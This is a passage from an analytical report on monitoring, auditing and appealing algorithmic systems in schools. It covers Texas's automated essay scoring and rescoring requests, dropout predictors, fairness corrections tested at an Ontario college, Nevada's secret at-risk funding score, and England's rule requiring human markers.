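Showing teachers preliminary scores is a useful check because they know what their students can do, but they are much more likely to report scores that are far too low than scores that are far too high. Complaints are also an uncertain measure of errors. Requests for rescoring in Texas nearly tripled in a year, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026), but districts may simply have become more willing to ask.

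An error may also reach beyond one state. Rhode Island gives its students the Massachusetts tests and uses the same contractor, and the *2025 RICAS Technical Report* from Rhode Island's education department (RIDE) describes the scoring as identical. States that share a system need to tell each other when they find a fault. Rhode Island moved to new testing and scoring platforms in 2025, but the timing does not show that a change of platform caused the errors in Massachusetts.

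### When the outcome is years away

Teachers cannot report a wrong dropout prediction as confidently as a wrong grade, because nobody yet knows what will happen to the student. If a district starts using a new predictor for its eighth-graders in autumn 2026, those students should graduate in summer 2031. By then the district will have scored five year groups but will know the outcome for only the first.

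The outcome will also reflect any help the students received, so successful tutoring can make a correct prediction look too pessimistic.

A district can still check the inputs from the first day. Naveed and colleagues list completeness, freshness and consistency among the properties to monitor. If a software fault records every absence as zero, risk scores will drop overnight, and a count of absences will show why. After Wisconsin cancelled its 2020 tests, eighth-graders' latest test results dated from sixth grade, which a freshness check would detect.

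Input checks produce many needless alerts. *Towards Automating the AI Operations Lifecycle* (2020) notes that input changes are fairly easy to detect but do not necessarily mean accuracy has fallen. Input checks also miss the more harmful kind of drift, in which the inputs look normal but their relationship to the outcome has changed.

Early proxies are outcomes that can be observed within months and are usually associated with dropping out, such as failing a course in ninth grade. Suppose 55% of earlier students with a predicted dropout risk of 40% to 60% failed a course by January of ninth grade, but only 35% of such students do this year. The district should find out why. The predicted risks may be too high, teachers may be grading more leniently, or the help these students receive may be working.

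A proxy can also improve while the real outcome stays the same. A school under pressure to reduce course failures might let students make up the credits with an easy online course, and those students might still drop out in eleventh grade. In the Midwestern trial, an early warning system reduced absence and course failure, but the trial ended too early to show whether more students graduated. Naveed and colleagues list proxy testing among six areas where monitoring in general needs work. A district can do some of this testing itself by checking, in year groups that have finished school, whether students who failed a course were much less likely to graduate than students with the same risk score who didn't.

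A comparison group is the best way to tell whether predictions were wrong or the help worked. If a school assigns scarce tutoring places by lottery, it can compare the risk scores of the students who miss out with what happens to them. A lottery fills every place, so it avoids leaving any empty for the sake of the data, which would be hard to defend. However, a student whom a counsellor would have chosen may lose out to one the counsellor would have ranked lower. The students without a place should still get everything the school normally offers.

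The district can test the predictor on each year group as it finishes. It should use the scores that counsellors saw at the time, because scores recalculated later may reflect corrected records or a newer model. Perdomo and colleagues did this for Wisconsin's eighth-grade predictor and found it less accurate in use than in testing. The district also needs to count the students whose outcomes it never learned, since those who moved away may have had unusually high risks.

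If the district retrains its predictor every year, this test evaluates a model it replaced long ago. The result is still useful when later models are likely to have the same fault. For example, if a model did badly because its training data were five years old, its successor will probably have the same problem.

### What a small group can show

Suppose the district has 50 English learners in each year group, and the predictor puts their average risk of not finishing on time at 20%, or about ten students. Their actual average risk is 30%, so too few of them get help.

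The district needs a limit that the count will seldom reach by chance. If it investigates whenever 16 or more of the 50 do not finish, a perfectly calibrated predictor would trigger a needless investigation about 3% of the time. But when the true risk is 30%, the count reaches 16 only 43% of the time, so the district is more likely than not to miss an error that affects one English learner in ten.

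The district would need about 130 English learners, or nearly three year groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the error while keeping the rate of needless investigations at 3%. The third group would not graduate until 2033, seven years after the launch. Lowering the limit to 14 would detect the error more often, but it would also raise the rate of needless investigations for a well-calibrated predictor to about 11%. Districts that use the same predictor could get an answer sooner by combining their results.

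A district that finds no statistically significant problem should not report that no problem exists. If 12 of the 50 English learners do not finish, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. Publishing that range would show parents how uncertain the estimate is.

Grading engines have the same problem on a shorter timescale. If English learners in a district write 300 essays, a 10% read-behind covers only 30 of them. The state can respond within days by having people read half of that group's essays. It must then give those essays less weight when it calculates the engine's overall agreement with human readers, or English learners will count five times as much as other students.

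### The monitoring plan

These checks are useful only if someone acts on the results. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 publications on monitoring machine learning systems and found that software does most of the detecting and reporting of problems, while people still do much of the investigating and responding. They also found little evidence that monitoring works in practice. Of the 78 publications that presented a method or tool, only nine tested it in live use and 45 gave no formal evaluation. A school should therefore be cautious about a vendor's promise that its software will detect drift automatically.

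A monitoring plan needs a measure, a limit, an owner and an action. The limits in this example are invented, and a real programme would set its own from past data.

| Measure | Limit | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between engine and human scores, by question | Three standard errors from the gap in the acceptance test | State's head of scoring | Pause that question, find the cause and rescore |
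| Gap on a single essay | Four points or more | Scoring supervisor | Correct the score the same day and read other essays from the batch |
| Scores on pre-scored answers | Any unexplained change | Vendor's engineer, who must tell the state | Return to the last version that passed |
| Students with missing attendance data | Twice last year's share | District data manager | Hold the risk list until the data are complete |
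| Course failures in each risk band | Outside the range expected by chance | District research office | Warn counsellors and check recent grades by hand |
| Students not finishing on time, in each finished year group | Outside the range expected by chance | District superintendent | Retrain the predictor, or stop using it if a simple rule does as well |

The limits for triggering an investigation should depend on how often staff check the measures. If a state checks 20 measures every week and investigates every result that would occur by chance only 5% of the time, it will have about one needless investigation a week, and staff will soon start ignoring them. With a limit of three standard errors, a needless investigation would come about once every four months, but small changes would take longer to notice. The delay is reasonable for an average, where staff can collect more data, but a good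 essay that was given a zero needs correcting at once.

A named person should be responsible for monitoring and have time set aside for it, because the work is dull when nothing is wrong. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that he worries most about long-term monitoring: "People stop checking." He wants states to report problems themselves rather than wait for a district to challenge its scores.

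The owner also needs the power to stop the system and something to use in its place. A state that has dismissed most of its human scorers cannot simply switch off its scoring engine midway through the testing season. It could keep some trained scorers on call and decide in advance which results it would delay. A district can stop using its dropout predictor more easily, because counsellors can work from recent absences and failed courses for a while. Wisconsin told its schools to do this with their own data in 2023. The district should restart the predictor only after the new version passes the test that the old one failed.

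## Auditing a system that a vendor controls

Staff can follow a monitoring plan only if they have the data it requires. When a vendor builds and runs the system, the contract may give the school little besides the scores.

In an audit, people who neither built a system nor run it examine it against written questions. Monitoring is continuous and mainly shows whether the system has changed since the school accepted it, so a dropout predictor that missed half of the struggling students at launch, and still does, could pass every monitoring check. An audit happens once or at long intervals, and auditors can consider whether the school should have accepted the system at all.

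### What an auditor can find out

| Access | Questions an auditor can answer | Questions still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | How many students does the system flag? Do scores jump from one month to the next? | Are the scores right? |
| Scores with student records and outcomes | How accurate are the scores? How many false alarms and missed students are there in each group? | Why did two similar students get different scores? |
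| The model and its training data | Which inputs matter most? Which students were missing from the training data? | Would a different design work better in use? |
| The power to change the model | Do errors fall if the developers drop an input, choose another outcome or retrain on newer students? | Does a flag lead to useful help? (This needs records of the help.) |

An auditor can learn a lot about a system without seeing its code if she can send invented records through it. She might submit the same record twice, changing only the student's gender, or pad an essay with sentences that add nothing to see whether its score rises.

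Scores, records and outcomes are enough for most fairness tests. Perdomo and colleagues used all three to find that Wisconsin's scores were racially miscalibrated, which The Markup could not have found from its counts of risk labels.

### Six corrections at an Ontario college

A college that cannot change a vendor's model can still change how it uses the scores, for example by setting a different threshold for one group. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such corrections in *Fairness Theatre*, using data from a public college in Ontario. The college had bought a platform that chooses and builds a model automatically. The college's data scientists could add inputs but could not adjust the algorithms the platform chose.

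The researchers could not experiment on the college's live system, so they built a substitute model of the same general type and treated it as a black box, as a vendor's contract would require. The data covered 168,550 students starting their first semester (97,599 domestic and 70,951 international). The model used 46 inputs known at enrolment, including high-school grades, programme, age and gender. It predicted whether a student would finish the programme within the time allowed, so a student who transferred elsewhere counted the same as one who failed.

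Half the records were used to train the model, a quarter to adjust the scores and set up the corrections, and the remaining 42,138 to test the results. The model ranked students fairly well, with an AUC of .86, but its errors differed between groups even before any correction.

| Group | Flagged | Finishers wrongly flagged | Non-finishers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 24% | 8% | 44% |
| International | 8% | 2% | 56% |
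| Women | 12% | 3% | 56% |
| Men | 23% | 7% | 41% |
| Under 25 | 21% | 6% | 43% |
| 25 to 35 | 9% | 2% | 62% |
| Over 35 | 9% | 3% | 67% |

Different base rates explain part of this. The published figures imply that about 34% of domestic students and 16% of international students did not finish. The test data also included 42 students whose gender was recorded as unknown, a category that mixed non-binary students with those who had not answered. The model wrongly flagged a third of the finishers among them, but with so few students the true rate could be between about 12% and 57%.

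The next table gives the results when the researchers tried to even out the predictions for domestic and international students.

| Correction | Domestic flagged | Domestic missed | International flagged | International missed | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 44% | 8% | 56% | – |
| GetFair: one new threshold for everyone | 21% | 50% | 8% | 56% | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers: scores readjusted separately for each group | 24% | 44% | 8% | 56% | 0 |
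| Reject option: borderline predictions changed according to group | 29% | 38% | 8% | 58% | 1,141 |
| Modification with bias scores: predictions reversed if a formula marks them as biased | 24% | 44% | 9% | 55% | 76 |
| Bias mitigation: some predictions replaced with an estimate for a similar student from the other group | 24% | 44% | 4% | 77% | 706 |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction: a separate threshold for each group, to flag about half of each | 53% | 16% | 56% | 9% | 15,485 |

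The last correction missed far fewer students, but only by flagging more than half of all students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. The researchers chose the 50% target, so this result is weak evidence about the method. A target of 15% would have produced a list advisers could work through.

### Why two corrections favoured the wrong group

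The reject option and bias mitigation both depend on identifying which group is at a disadvantage. The researchers' versions treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Both corrections therefore gave favourable predictions to the group that already received them at a higher rate.

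Bias mitigation removed the flags from 706 international students, nearly half of those flagged in that group. The published rates imply that about 580 of the 706 did not finish. A favourable prediction did not help those students, because it took them off the list of students advisers would contact.

McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, this time treating the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged. The reject option now narrowed the gap in flag rates from 16 points to about nine. Bias mitigation changed no predictions, because its checks could only correct predictions for a minority group.

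The researchers partly blame vendor contracts, which they say keep colleges from detecting or overriding such mistakes. But they found this one using only scores, group labels and outcomes. A college with the same data could have found it too, if it had someone with the time and skill to count errors by group.

They use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that make the figures on a college's dashboard look fairer while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. The term applies even if nobody intends to deceive. Their clearest example is modification with bias scores, applied to gender.

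| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers wrongly flagged | 3.4% | 0.2% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Non-finishers missed | 56% | 84% | 41% | 73% |

A dashboard that tracked only the gap in false alarms would show it shrinking from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3. It would not show that the advisers' lists now omitted about 3,400 more students who were not going to finish.

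### When a correction is still worth trying

The study covers one college and simulates the limits a vendor contract imposes. The researchers could not check whether their model's predictions resembled those of the real system, and they do not expect the exact error rates to apply elsewhere. They had no record of which students had received help, and no data on race or disability. Some of the corrections were simplified versions of published methods. The study is therefore good evidence that a college should test a correction before using it, but weaker evidence that such corrections cannot work.

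A rerun of the reject option gives modest support for adjustments like this. The share of non-finishers missed fell from 56% to 46% among international students and rose from 44% to 50% among domestic students, while the total number of flags fell slightly. A college that wanted to miss similar shares of both groups might reasonably accept that trade-off. If it can't change the model or leave the contract, doing nothing would keep the original gap.

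Such a college should base the number of students it flags on how many its advisers can see, then count the false positives and false negatives among past students before it changes anyone's prediction. It also has to justify treating two students with the same score differently because of their group, which some students and courts may not accept.

### Nevada's risk score for school funding

Nevada used a vendor's score to decide which students qualified their districts for extra funding. The state gives districts more money for "at-risk" students, who used to be those whose family income qualified them for free or reduced-price school lunches. According to The Nevada Independent, a 2023 law changed the definition to the fifth of students who most needed help to graduate. To identify them, the state used the GRAD score from Infinite Campus, the student-records company. The score ran from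 50 to 150, a low score meant a low chance of graduating, and the cut-off was 72.

The Nevada Department of Education compared the two systems.

| | Fiscal year 2022 | Fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Lunch eligibility | GRAD score |
| Students counted as at risk | 247,286 | 63,325 |
| Extra funding per student | $243 | $3,137 |
| Total | $60.3 million | $198.7 million |

By this count, about 184,000 fewer students had the label. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* gives a starting figure of 288,000, which would make the drop about 225,000. The state more than tripled the total funding while giving it to far fewer students. Guy Hobbs, who chairs the state's Commission on School Funding, argued that spreading the money over more students dilutes it. That is a sensible reason to target the money, provided the score finds the students who need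 it most.

The state's own review did not test whether the at-risk score predicts graduation accurately. In *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, written for the state, Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025) described the score as more precise than broad categories such as poverty, "assuming" that its predictions are accurate. They found that 60% of labelled students scored at the lowest level in English, compared with 26% of other students, but some of this agreement is built in because test results are among the inputs to the at-risk score. They also found that the label applied to 46% of Black students and 9% of White students. An auditor would need to compare earlier at-risk scores with graduation records to judge whether that gap was justified.

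The label was also unstable. Of 63,047 students funded as at risk based on their 2022–23 scores, 16,984 lost the label a year later because their scores changed. Another 19,055 students gained it. Washoe County's count of at-risk students fell by 36%. It would have fallen by 7% under direct certification, which identifies students whose families receive certain public benefits. A Washoe representative told lawmakers that the district's at-risk funding had dropped from $15 million to $10 million in 2024.

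Because the cut-off is always the lowest fifth, a student can lose the label by improving or because other students get worse. If a school spends the money on a tutor and the tutoring works, it may lose the funding for the tutor. *HOPE FOR SYSTEMIC SUPPORT FOR AT-RISK STUDENTS REDUCED TO TRIAGE* (2026), from Educate Nevada Now, an advocacy group that opposes the system, calls this "punishing success".

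### What districts could learn about the score

District officials could see each student's score in real time, and a list of the 75 inputs was public, but the weight of each input remained secret. Selena Torres, a state lawmaker and charter-school director, said the secrecy made it hard for schools to design the right support.

Publishing the weights might not have helped much. In *Understanding the GRAD Score*, a presentation to the Commission, Schaaf and Budijono of Infinite Campus call it a myth that the score is a sum of weighted inputs. When the effect of one input depends on the others, ten absences may matter more for a student with failing grades than for one with good grades, so absences have no single weight. A school could still ask how much higher a particular student's score would be if she had missed five fewer days.

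Even the list of inputs was uncertain. Great Basin Sun reported that the model had used race and gender at first but no longer did. Yet the Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025) records a November 2025 discussion of gender as a factor in the algorithm. School leaders also worried that the factors could change without notice, and Christie and colleagues, writing for the company in 2019, said that inputs might be added or removed over time. A district whose count fell therefore could not be sure whether its students or the model had changed.

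Nevada has since looked for alternatives. In October 2025, a subcommittee asked for figures on a definition that combined family poverty with low test scores, according to the Nevada State Board of Education's *Summary Minutes of the Board Meeting* (2025). The following month, members of the funding commission suggested smoothing the yearly swings and building an index that would imitate the score with fewer inputs. A 2025 law prevented any new measure from taking effect before the 2026–27 school year, according to the Nevada Department of Education's *2025 Session Board Impacts* (2025).

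The number of students funded as at risk has kept falling. In *Updates from Enrollment Trends and Weighted Funding Work Groups*, Brown and Tonking (2026) put it at 50,970 for fiscal year 2026 and calculated that averaging two years of counts would raise it to 55,882. The score was still in use in May 2026, when the Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) listed removing the fixed fifth from the law as a possible proposal. The commission had first voted for that change in March 2024.

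### Reasons for secrecy

Vendors have a legitimate interest in keeping their code and training data secret, because a rival could use them to copy a product that took years to build. But a rival cannot rebuild a model from its list of inputs, its definition of the outcome and its error rates. An independent auditor can examine the code and training data under a confidentiality agreement.

Another argument for secrecy is that people who understand a system can game it. Nevada's districts had a motive, since each student just below the cut-off brought in more than $3,000. But hiding the weights gave little protection, because anyone can guess that absences lower the score, and staff who see scores in real time can alter a record and see the effect on the score. Checking the attendance records would be a better safeguard. The argument is stronger for grading engines, which students can game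 by changing how they write. But if an engine gives higher marks for such tricks, it is faulty, and the education authority needs to know.

Student privacy is a good reason not to publish training data or results for very small groups. Tanner and colleagues withheld some figures for seven small Nevada districts because the figures might have identified students. An auditor can still work with the full records on a secure system and publish only totals.

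A school has a duty to explain its decisions even when a vendor keeps its system secret. A parent who asks why her daughter did not get a tutoring place needs to know which records the school used, whether they were correct, what the score predicts and who made the decision, but she does not need the source code. If the vendor's secrecy prevents the school from answering, the school should not treat the score as decisive. In a story carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, Jordan Abbott, a school-finance researcher at New America, called Nevada's use of data "admirable" but said such spending decisions need "transparency, accountability and evaluation mechanisms" from the start.

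### What to put in the contract

A school has the most influence over a vendor before it signs. Six terms would make a useful audit possible.

| Term | What the vendor must provide | What the school could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Input list | Every input, where it comes from, and the dates it entered or left the model | Whether a score uses gender |
| Outcome definition | The exact rule for success and failure, including transfers and late finishers | Whether the model predicts what the school wants to prevent |
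| Group results | False alarms, missed students and calibration for each group, with the number of students | Whether the model misses more students in one group |
| Notice of changes | A warning before each update, with old and new scores for the same students | Whether a sudden shift comes from the students or the model |
| Data export | Every score with its date and model version, in a file the school can keep after the contract ends | How accurate the scores were once outcomes are known |
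| Right to test | Permission for an independent auditor to submit test cases, examine the model and publish the findings | Why similar students or essays get different scores |

For a grading engine, the data export should include the essays and any human scores, and the outcome definition should explain how the vendor resolved disagreements between markers.

McConvey and colleagues also recommend that vendors disclose who was in the training data, and that colleges have the right to retrain a model when their circumstances change. They want contracts to include remedies if gaps between groups exceed an agreed limit. That limit should cover missed students as well as false alarms. Otherwise, a vendor could meet it with the kind of correction that hid 3,400 struggling students in Ontario.

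McConvey and colleagues cite research showing that technical complexity and uncooperative vendors often make a right to audit ineffective, and that many public bodies lack the expertise to write useful terms. The contract should therefore set a deadline for the vendor to hand over data, say who pays for the audit, and let the school withhold payment if the vendor does not cooperate. These terms also need to cover AI features that arrive through a cheap subscription, a donation or an update to existing software, since these can bypass the usual review.

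A group of buyers has more bargaining power against a large supplier than a single college, which has little. Education Week (2024) reported that in six states, including Nevada, Kentucky and North Carolina, every district used Infinite Campus. Those states could ask for the same terms and share the cost of one audit, although each would still need to test the results on its own students.

A school already bound by a weaker contract can still save each score and the student's record on the day the score arrives. It can later use this data to measure the errors for each group without the vendor's help.

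## Human review and appeals

A good contract can give a school evidence that a score is wrong, but that helps the student only if someone has the power to change the score. A Texas spokesperson said the state's system "keeps human judgment at the center of scoring", San Angelo LIVE! reported, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight. But people can do at least four different jobs in such a system, and their powers depend on the job.

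| Job | What the reviewer sees | What she has time for | What she may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring alongside the engine | Every answer | A full reading of each one, at a cost that removes much of the saving | Any score, before results come out |
| Reviewing selected cases | Answers the engine finds doubtful or unusual, and a random sample | A full reading of perhaps a quarter of all answers | The scores of those answers only |
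| Watching totals | Averages, agreement figures and counts | A regular look at reports | The engine, by having it paused or rebuilt |
| Hearing appeals | Answers that somebody has questioned | A full reading, often weeks after the test | The score of that answer, and in Texas only upwards |

A counsellor who reviews a dropout predictor's list of flagged students can decide that one of them needs no help, but the list doesn't show her the students the predictor missed.

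Texas uses the last three arrangements. People who review selected cases there get a fair amount of time. According to the Texas Education Agency, two people read every essay sent for human scoring, and if their scores for ideas or conventions are more than a point apart, an expert's score replaces both. The people who monitor totals get four reports a day. But human scores can arrive late. When the developers rebuilt the essay models a few days after testing closed in spring 2024, they used only 17% of the randomly chosen essays, and 6% of those for the tenth-grade question.

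About one in ten essays that spring, some 320,000, got an automatic zero and never reached a human scorer. Most of these had eight words or fewer, or were mainly copied from the passage, the question or the directions. Many surely deserved a zero, but the state did not routinely have people check individual essays in this group. A wrongly applied zero could therefore be corrected only if somebody asked for a rescore.

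### England requires a person

In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to England's awarding organisations, the bodies that run regulated qualifications, to say that AI may not be the sole marker of a student's work. One of the two reasons Ofqual (2024) gave is that its rules already require human judgement in marking. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes the definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Under that definition, software could not decide a review alone either. Gateway adds that the rule covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

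The other reason is precaution, as Ofqual thinks that bias, errors and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair. Around 240 organisations issue about 11 million certificates a year, which affect students' further study and jobs. Ofqual does see a role for AI in checking human marking. It also distinguishes AI from computer marking that follows rules set by experts, so a machine can still mark an ordinary multiple-choice test.

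Texas's scoring system would almost certainly break the English rule, because most scores come from the engine alone. Massachusetts comes closer to satisfying it in tenth grade, where a person scores every essay.

In *Using AI in marking* (January 2026), two Ofqual staff wrote that AI was "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". One of their arguments is that students can challenge a mark, but if AI produced it, the explanation may be unreliable or missing. This argument is stronger for the decision a student and her teacher make about whether a challenge is worthwhile than for the review itself, because a person can mark the answer again without knowing how the engine reached its score.

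Ofqual published a new version of its approach to regulating AI on 16 July 2026. In the summary, it gives more prominence to innovation and economic growth and promises that regulation will stay proportionate. The update did not signal a change on marking. An announcement reproduced in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, from BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, said the "regulatory approach remains the same".

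The e-Assessment Association, a membership body that includes technology providers, welcomed Ofqual's AI update but wanted faster progress. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that exam boards already double-mark and moderate because human markers get tired, disagree with one another and drift. It says the right test is whether AI can improve marking within those checks. It cites a project in which AI agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, across tens of thousands of answers, and sent less certain ones to people.

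The point about human marking is sound, but the 91% figure is hard to interpret without knowing the type of question. On a random sample in Texas in 2024, the engine agreed with human scorers on 93% to 98% of one-point questions about rewriting sentences, 72% to 82% of two-point reading questions, and only 49% to 59% of essays when scoring ideas out of six. Compared with these results, 91% would be slightly low for the sentence-rewriting questions but very high for the essays.

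The association and Ofqual disagree mainly about where people should be involved. The association is content for people to supervise the process and read the doubtful cases, whereas Ofqual wants human judgement in the marking itself. Ofqual's staff accept that the evidence has to be specific to each context, since marking maths and marking English have different requirements. If Ofqual ever relaxes the rule, it would be more sensible to start with short answers that leave little room for judgement than with essays.

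### Correcting the engine or copying it

Human review of a scoring engine's marks helps only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with them. A marker who sees that the engine gave an essay a 2 may look for reasons to give it a 2. Texas avoids this by hiding the engine's score from its human scorers. Schools where teachers approve or change a suggested mark don't have this protection, because the teachers see the engine's mark.

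An exam board could measure the effect with old essays, so that no student's result is at stake. It would change the engine's score on some of them, show the scores to half the markers at random, and have the other half mark without them. A simple measure of deference is

D = (s − b) / (e − b)

where e is the score the board displays, b is the average mark from people who did not see it, and s is the average from people who did. If D is 0, the markers ignored the displayed score, and if it is 1, they copied it. Say the unprompted markers average 4 out of 6, the board displays a 2, and the markers who see it average 3.2. Then D is 0.4, so the markers moved 40% of the way towards a wrong score.

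The board would also need to include essays with a correct score, since neither high agreement with the engine nor a large number of corrections proves that a marker reviews well. In the 2024 Texas sample, the engine and the human readers were at least two points apart on ideas for 7% to 13% of essays, depending on the question. If the engine were badly wrong on ten essays in a batch of 100, a marker who approved every score would agree with it perfectly but correct none of the ten. Another marker might change 30 scores, fixing eight of the bad ones but spoiling 22 good ones.

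Schools cannot hide a dropout predictor's score from the counsellor, because the system exists to provide it. There is little evidence on how staff respond to these scores. Employment caseworkers in Liu and colleagues' pilot mostly ignored their tool, and the Georgia State study could not compare advisers' choices with the risk scores.

Staff can also make things worse by overruling a prediction if they have a bias like the Guatemalan principals' tendency to name boys. A district that wants to know whether its counsellors improve on the predictor should have them record their judgement of each student before they see the score. It can then compare the judgements and scores with what happens to the students, allowing for the help each student received.

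### Texas rescoring requests

Appeals in Texas have grown rapidly. *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (Menchaca, 2026) gives the state's figures for written answers on reading tests. The Dallas figures in the table come from Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) and Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarizes The Texas Tribune's reporting.

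| Spring | Requests, statewide | Scores raised | Dallas requests | Dallas share raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | not reported | more than 4,600 | 43% |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 by late July (28%) | 5,420 | 35% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 (21%) | more than 5,100 | 34% |

The 2024 row cannot be right as it stands, because Dallas alone appears to have made more requests than the whole state. The Dallas figure counts answers and may include other subjects or several answers from one test.

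Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributes the growth to superintendents learning that they can ask. Rachel White, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, instead sees a lack of trust among educators who read their students' essays and disagree with the scores. Easier access to students' answers may also have contributed. For the December 2023 test, the Texas Education Agency let district coordinators see only answers with a score of zero, and only by appointment. From spring 2026, according to the Texas Education Agency (2025), districts could download written answers for a whole class, school or district.

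Statewide, the share of requests that succeeded fell as the number of requests rose, which suggests that districts were sending in weaker cases. Some scores would rise on review even if nobody had made a mistake. In 2024, two human readers disagreed on the ideas score, which runs from 0 to 3, for 31% to 40% of essays. If half of those differences are upwards, a single new reader would raise 16% to 20% of ideas scores by chance. Texas never lowers a score on review, so these chance differences can only help the student.

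### What the 58% shows

Of the scores that Texas raised in 2026, the engine had given 58% and people 42%. People score only about a quarter of the answers, so their scores were raised at about twice the rate of the engine's.

This doesn't show that people are worse, either, because the state sends them the hard cases. In spring 2024, about two-thirds of the answers people scored were ones the engine had flagged as doubtful or unusual, and the other third came from the random sample. Doubtful answers often lie between two score points, where a second reader is most likely to disagree.

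Nor do districts choose at random. A Texas official told one superintendent that they usually appeal tests with a reasonable chance of a change. The missing number is how many requests concerned each kind of scorer. If each raised score came from one request, the same 58% fits quite different stories:

| Share of requests about engine scores | Engine scores raised on request | Human scores raised on request |
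|---|---|---|
| 72% | 17% | 31% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 40% | 30% | 14% |

Even that number would not be conclusive, because the answers would still differ in difficulty. The best evidence would come from the tenth of answers that Texas randomly selects for human scoring, since each answer has both an engine score and a human score. Experts could mark a sample of these without knowing either score, and the state could publish which score was closer to the experts' on average, including cases where the right score was lower.

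In the 2024 random sample of essays, two people gave the same score for ideas 60% to 69% of the time, and each of the engine's two component models matched a person 60% to 74% of the time. This suggests the engine was about as consistent with people as they were with one another. The data don't show whether the scores were accurate, and the state has since used new questions with new models.

In July 2025 a Texas court made a similar point when it rejected a lawsuit by school districts that had criticised computer scoring. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore shows whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". The Longview News-Journal reported appeal results that are harder to dismiss as ordinary disagreement. Dallas appealed about 450 third-grade tests that year, and 85% received higher scores, with nearly 40% of those rising by at least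 four points out of ten. Statewide, about 70% of third-grade appeals succeeded.

The first scoring of that question probably went wrong, but the figures do not show whether the engine, the rules for automatic zeros or the human scorers caused the problem. The zeros are worth checking because 15% of third-grade essays got one in 2024 for being too short or mostly copied. If similar rules applied in 2025 and the new readers gave credit for partly copied essays, some scores would have risen from zero.

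State officials point out that scores changed for less than 0.5% of written answers in the 2026 reading tests. This is a weak measure of the error rate because it leaves out any errors in answers that nobody reread.

### Who asks and who pays

A district requesting a rescore must supply a purchase order number for a possible $50 fee per request, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. If every unsuccessful request in 2026 was charged, districts owed about $2.6 million, including about $170,000 for Dallas. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram relayed a report that Arlington's district had spent over $200,000 on rescoring more than 4,000 tests. Arlington submitted 4,370 requests, which would cost $218,500 if none succeeded, so the reported sum may be the bill before any refunds.

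Appeals can benefit students greatly. At Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, 22 of 59 appealed tests received higher scores, and seven students went from failing to passing, which spared some of them a remedial class. The principal, Ben Jones, thought that few parents at his school, where most families have low incomes, would have risked $50 of their own money on an appeal.

More than 250 of about 1,200 districts and charter networks requested rescores in 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that nearly 90% of them had at least one score go up, but that share can be high even if most rescores don't raise a score. For example, a district that submits ten tests, each with a one-in-five chance of a higher score, has an 89% chance of at least one increase. North East Independent School District reviewed its results and decided that requesting rescores would not help its scores or ratings.

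School ratings give districts a different motive for appealing scores than students have. Dallas estimated that rescoring had raised the ratings of five of its schools. A district with limited money will naturally appeal tests close to a cut-off that counts towards its ratings, but not an essay that was scored too low if the student still passed comfortably. If a district requests no rescoring, its students get no second reading.

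The state has reduced this inequality a little. Since December 2025 it has automatically rescored essays for free when the student is within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency (2026). One district responded by saving its own rescore requests for students who were two points short. Automatic rescoring could also provide better evidence than appeals do, because a rule selects the students whether or not anyone complains. For the first round, districts received the original and new scores side by side, and the Texas Education Agency's *STAAR Grades 3–8 2026 Test Administration Reporting Student Data File Format* lists a new field for automatic rescores. The results would still cover only students near a cut-off.

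The largest correction in 2026 was made without appeals. In *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), The Gilmer Mirror reports that experts reviewed the very short typed answers on more than 1.6 million reading tests and gave about 27,200 students extra credit. For example, they might accept "ferst" for "first". The essay engine had scored none of these answers. The review helped about twice as many students as rescoring requests did, including students whose districts would never have asked. When a faulty rule affects many students, checking every affected answer is fairer and more thorough than waiting for complaints.

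### Why a risk label is harder to appeal

Many students never learn that a dropout predictor has scored them, whereas they would know about a low mark. The two teenagers near Milwaukee found out only when they heard about Wisconsin's system. Schools also don't release these labels on a set day, as they do with exam results, so students have no obvious time to object.

If a student objects to a dropout prediction, there is no answer script for a second person to mark. A 45% risk means that about 45% of similar students are expected to drop out, so her graduating would not prove the forecast wrong. By then, any good or harm from the label would also have already happened.

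A student flagged as at risk of dropping out can challenge the record, its interpretation or the school's response, and each challenge needs a different remedy. If the school logged 15 absences that belonged to another student, staff can correct the record and run the model again. If she missed those 15 days because she was in hospital, the data are accurate and a new run gives the same score, so she needs a counsellor with the authority to set the score aside. She may also accept that she is at risk but object to leaving her art class for extra maths. The school makes that decision, and a teacher or principal can reverse it without changing the model.

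Human review and appeals can work only if the school tells families that it uses a predictor, shows them the student's record and the action that followed, and names somebody who can change it.

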